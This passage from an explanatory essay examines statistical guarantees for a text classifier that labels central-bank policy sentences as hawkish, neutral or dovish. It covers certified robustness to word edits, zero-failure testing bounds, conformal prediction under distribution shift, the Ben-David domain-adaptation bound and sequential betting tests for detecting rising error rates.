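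Masking and deletion have the opposite problem. They use no synonym list, so a one-word certificate covers every possible replacement, including opposites. If the classifier labels "The Committee decided to raise its policy rate" hawkish with such a certificate, it must give the same label when "lower" replaces "raise". A certificate that covers deletions can also guarantee that removing "not" leaves the label unchanged. For a policy sentence, a large certificate may prove that the classifier ignores the decisive word. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a stand-in for preserving meaning.

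A certificate also does not show whether the label is correct. A classifier that labels every sentence neutral would qualify for a certificate for every sentence and every possible change. Published figures for certified accuracy avoid this problem by counting only correct labels, but this is impossible for new sentences, whose correct labels are unknown. The IMF classifier mislabels the sentiment of roughly 30% of its held-out sentences, and smoothing could certify some of those wrong labels.

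### No failures in 300 trials

Random testing gives a guarantee about how often something goes wrong. Suppose a team draws 300 sentences at random, replaces "25 basis points" and similar phrases with approved equivalents, and finds that no label changes. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 0.05 gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 trials produce no failures, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n trials without a failure, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

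A rate of 1% would still mean 210,000 errors in 21 million sentences. The calculation assumes independent trials. With 20 sentences from each document and the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, 300 sentences are equivalent to only about 103 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 3%.

A result from random testing does not cover inputs that someone chooses. If a sentence has 741 permitted versions and the classifier fails on exactly one, 300 random draws will miss that version about two thirds of the time, but someone who tries all 741 will find it.

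### Conformal coverage

Conformal prediction, which Leong used to decide when a classifier should abstain, guarantees how often a set of labels contains the correct one. In its simplest form, a team takes 99 labelled sentences that played no part in training. For each one, it calculates a score:

score = 1 − probability of the correct label

The method sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.80. For a new sentence, the classifier returns every label with a score of 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20. If the probabilities are 0.66 for hawkish, 0.24 for neutral and 0.10 for dovish, it returns hawkish and neutral.

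If the new sentence and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, and in that case the set contains the correct label.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor one will return larger, less useful sets. The 90% is also an average over all sentences. If 80% of sentences are neutral and 20% hawkish, the sets could contain the correct label for 96% of neutral sentences and only 66% of hawkish ones. A team can calibrate each class separately, but it needs enough labelled sentences from each.

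Exchangeability fails when someone chooses wording to fool the classifier, and can fail as time passes. If the 99 sentences date from 2015–2024 and the new one from 2027, the proof does not establish that the new sentence's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Reweighting the calibration examples, as Leong did, restores the guarantee only if the weights are accurate and the labelling rule stays the same. Leong had to estimate the weights and describes the result as a heuristic without a guarantee.

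### A bound for text from a new period

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, gave a general limit on the error of a classifier when the data change. In simplified form, for an old and a new period, it is

new error ≤ old error + D + λ

D measures how much the texts have changed. It is the largest difference between the two periods in how often any two classifiers of the same kind disagree. λ is the lowest error, summed over both periods, that any single classifier of that kind could achieve. If the old error is 8%, D is 10% and λ is 5%, the new error is at most 23%.

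A team can estimate the error on old texts from their labels, and D from unlabelled text. But for a flexible network, D can be so large that the limit is uninformative. Leong's logistic regression separated old texts from new ones perfectly, and if classifiers of the relevant kind can do the same, D may be close to its maximum of 100%.

The last term, λ, is a more fundamental problem. Suppose that the same texts appear in both periods, so D is zero, and that the classifier made no errors in the old period. Suppose also that 10% of sentences contain a phrase whose meaning has reversed, as can happen with "will act as appropriate". Any classifier given only the sentence must get that 10% wrong in one period or the other, so λ is 10%. The new error is also 10%, even though the first two terms are both zero.

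Estimating λ requires labels from the new period, and a team that has those labels can measure the error on that period directly, without the bound. The formula is more useful for explaining why monitoring unlabelled text can't guarantee accuracy.

### Assumptions about change

The same argument applies to any test on past text. Given the same past, the correct labels could continue to match the classifier's predictions, or central banks could start using its most reliable phrases in the opposite sense. Every such test gives the same result in both cases, so none can show which will happen. A guarantee about future accuracy therefore needs an assumption about how much can change.

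Defenders of such guarantees can reply that central banks are unlikely to reverse the meaning of familiar phrases overnight, because they want investors to understand them. A team can turn this into a stated limit, for example that no more than 2% of the combined distribution of texts and correct labels changes each year. If this limit holds, accuracy can't fall by more than 2 percentage points a year, so a classifier that starts at 80% will still have at least 76% after two years. Measured decay over past decades helps the team choose a plausible limit, although a calm decade will make the limit look safer than it is.

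The team can also monitor the guarantee in a way that limits false alarms however long the monitoring continues. Leong describes a betting test, which can be adapted to labelled audits. Suppose the team wants to know if the error rate rises above 20%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each randomly chosen sentence that economists label:

new stake = old stake × [1 + 0.5 × (error − 0.20)]

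Here "error" is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, so each mistake multiplies the stake by 1.4 and each correct label multiplies it by 0.9. If the error rate never exceeds 20%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The guarantee did not strictly hold in Leong's version because the reference value was an estimate, but here the team sets the 20% itself.

This makes the reply convincing for slow change, but the alarm still comes after accuracy has fallen. If the error rate jumps to 30%, the stake takes roughly 110 labelled sentences to reach 20, which is more than three months at 96 sentences per quarter. A team that publishes an index can retrain the classifier and correct the last few months, but a spam filter can't take back messages it has already let through.
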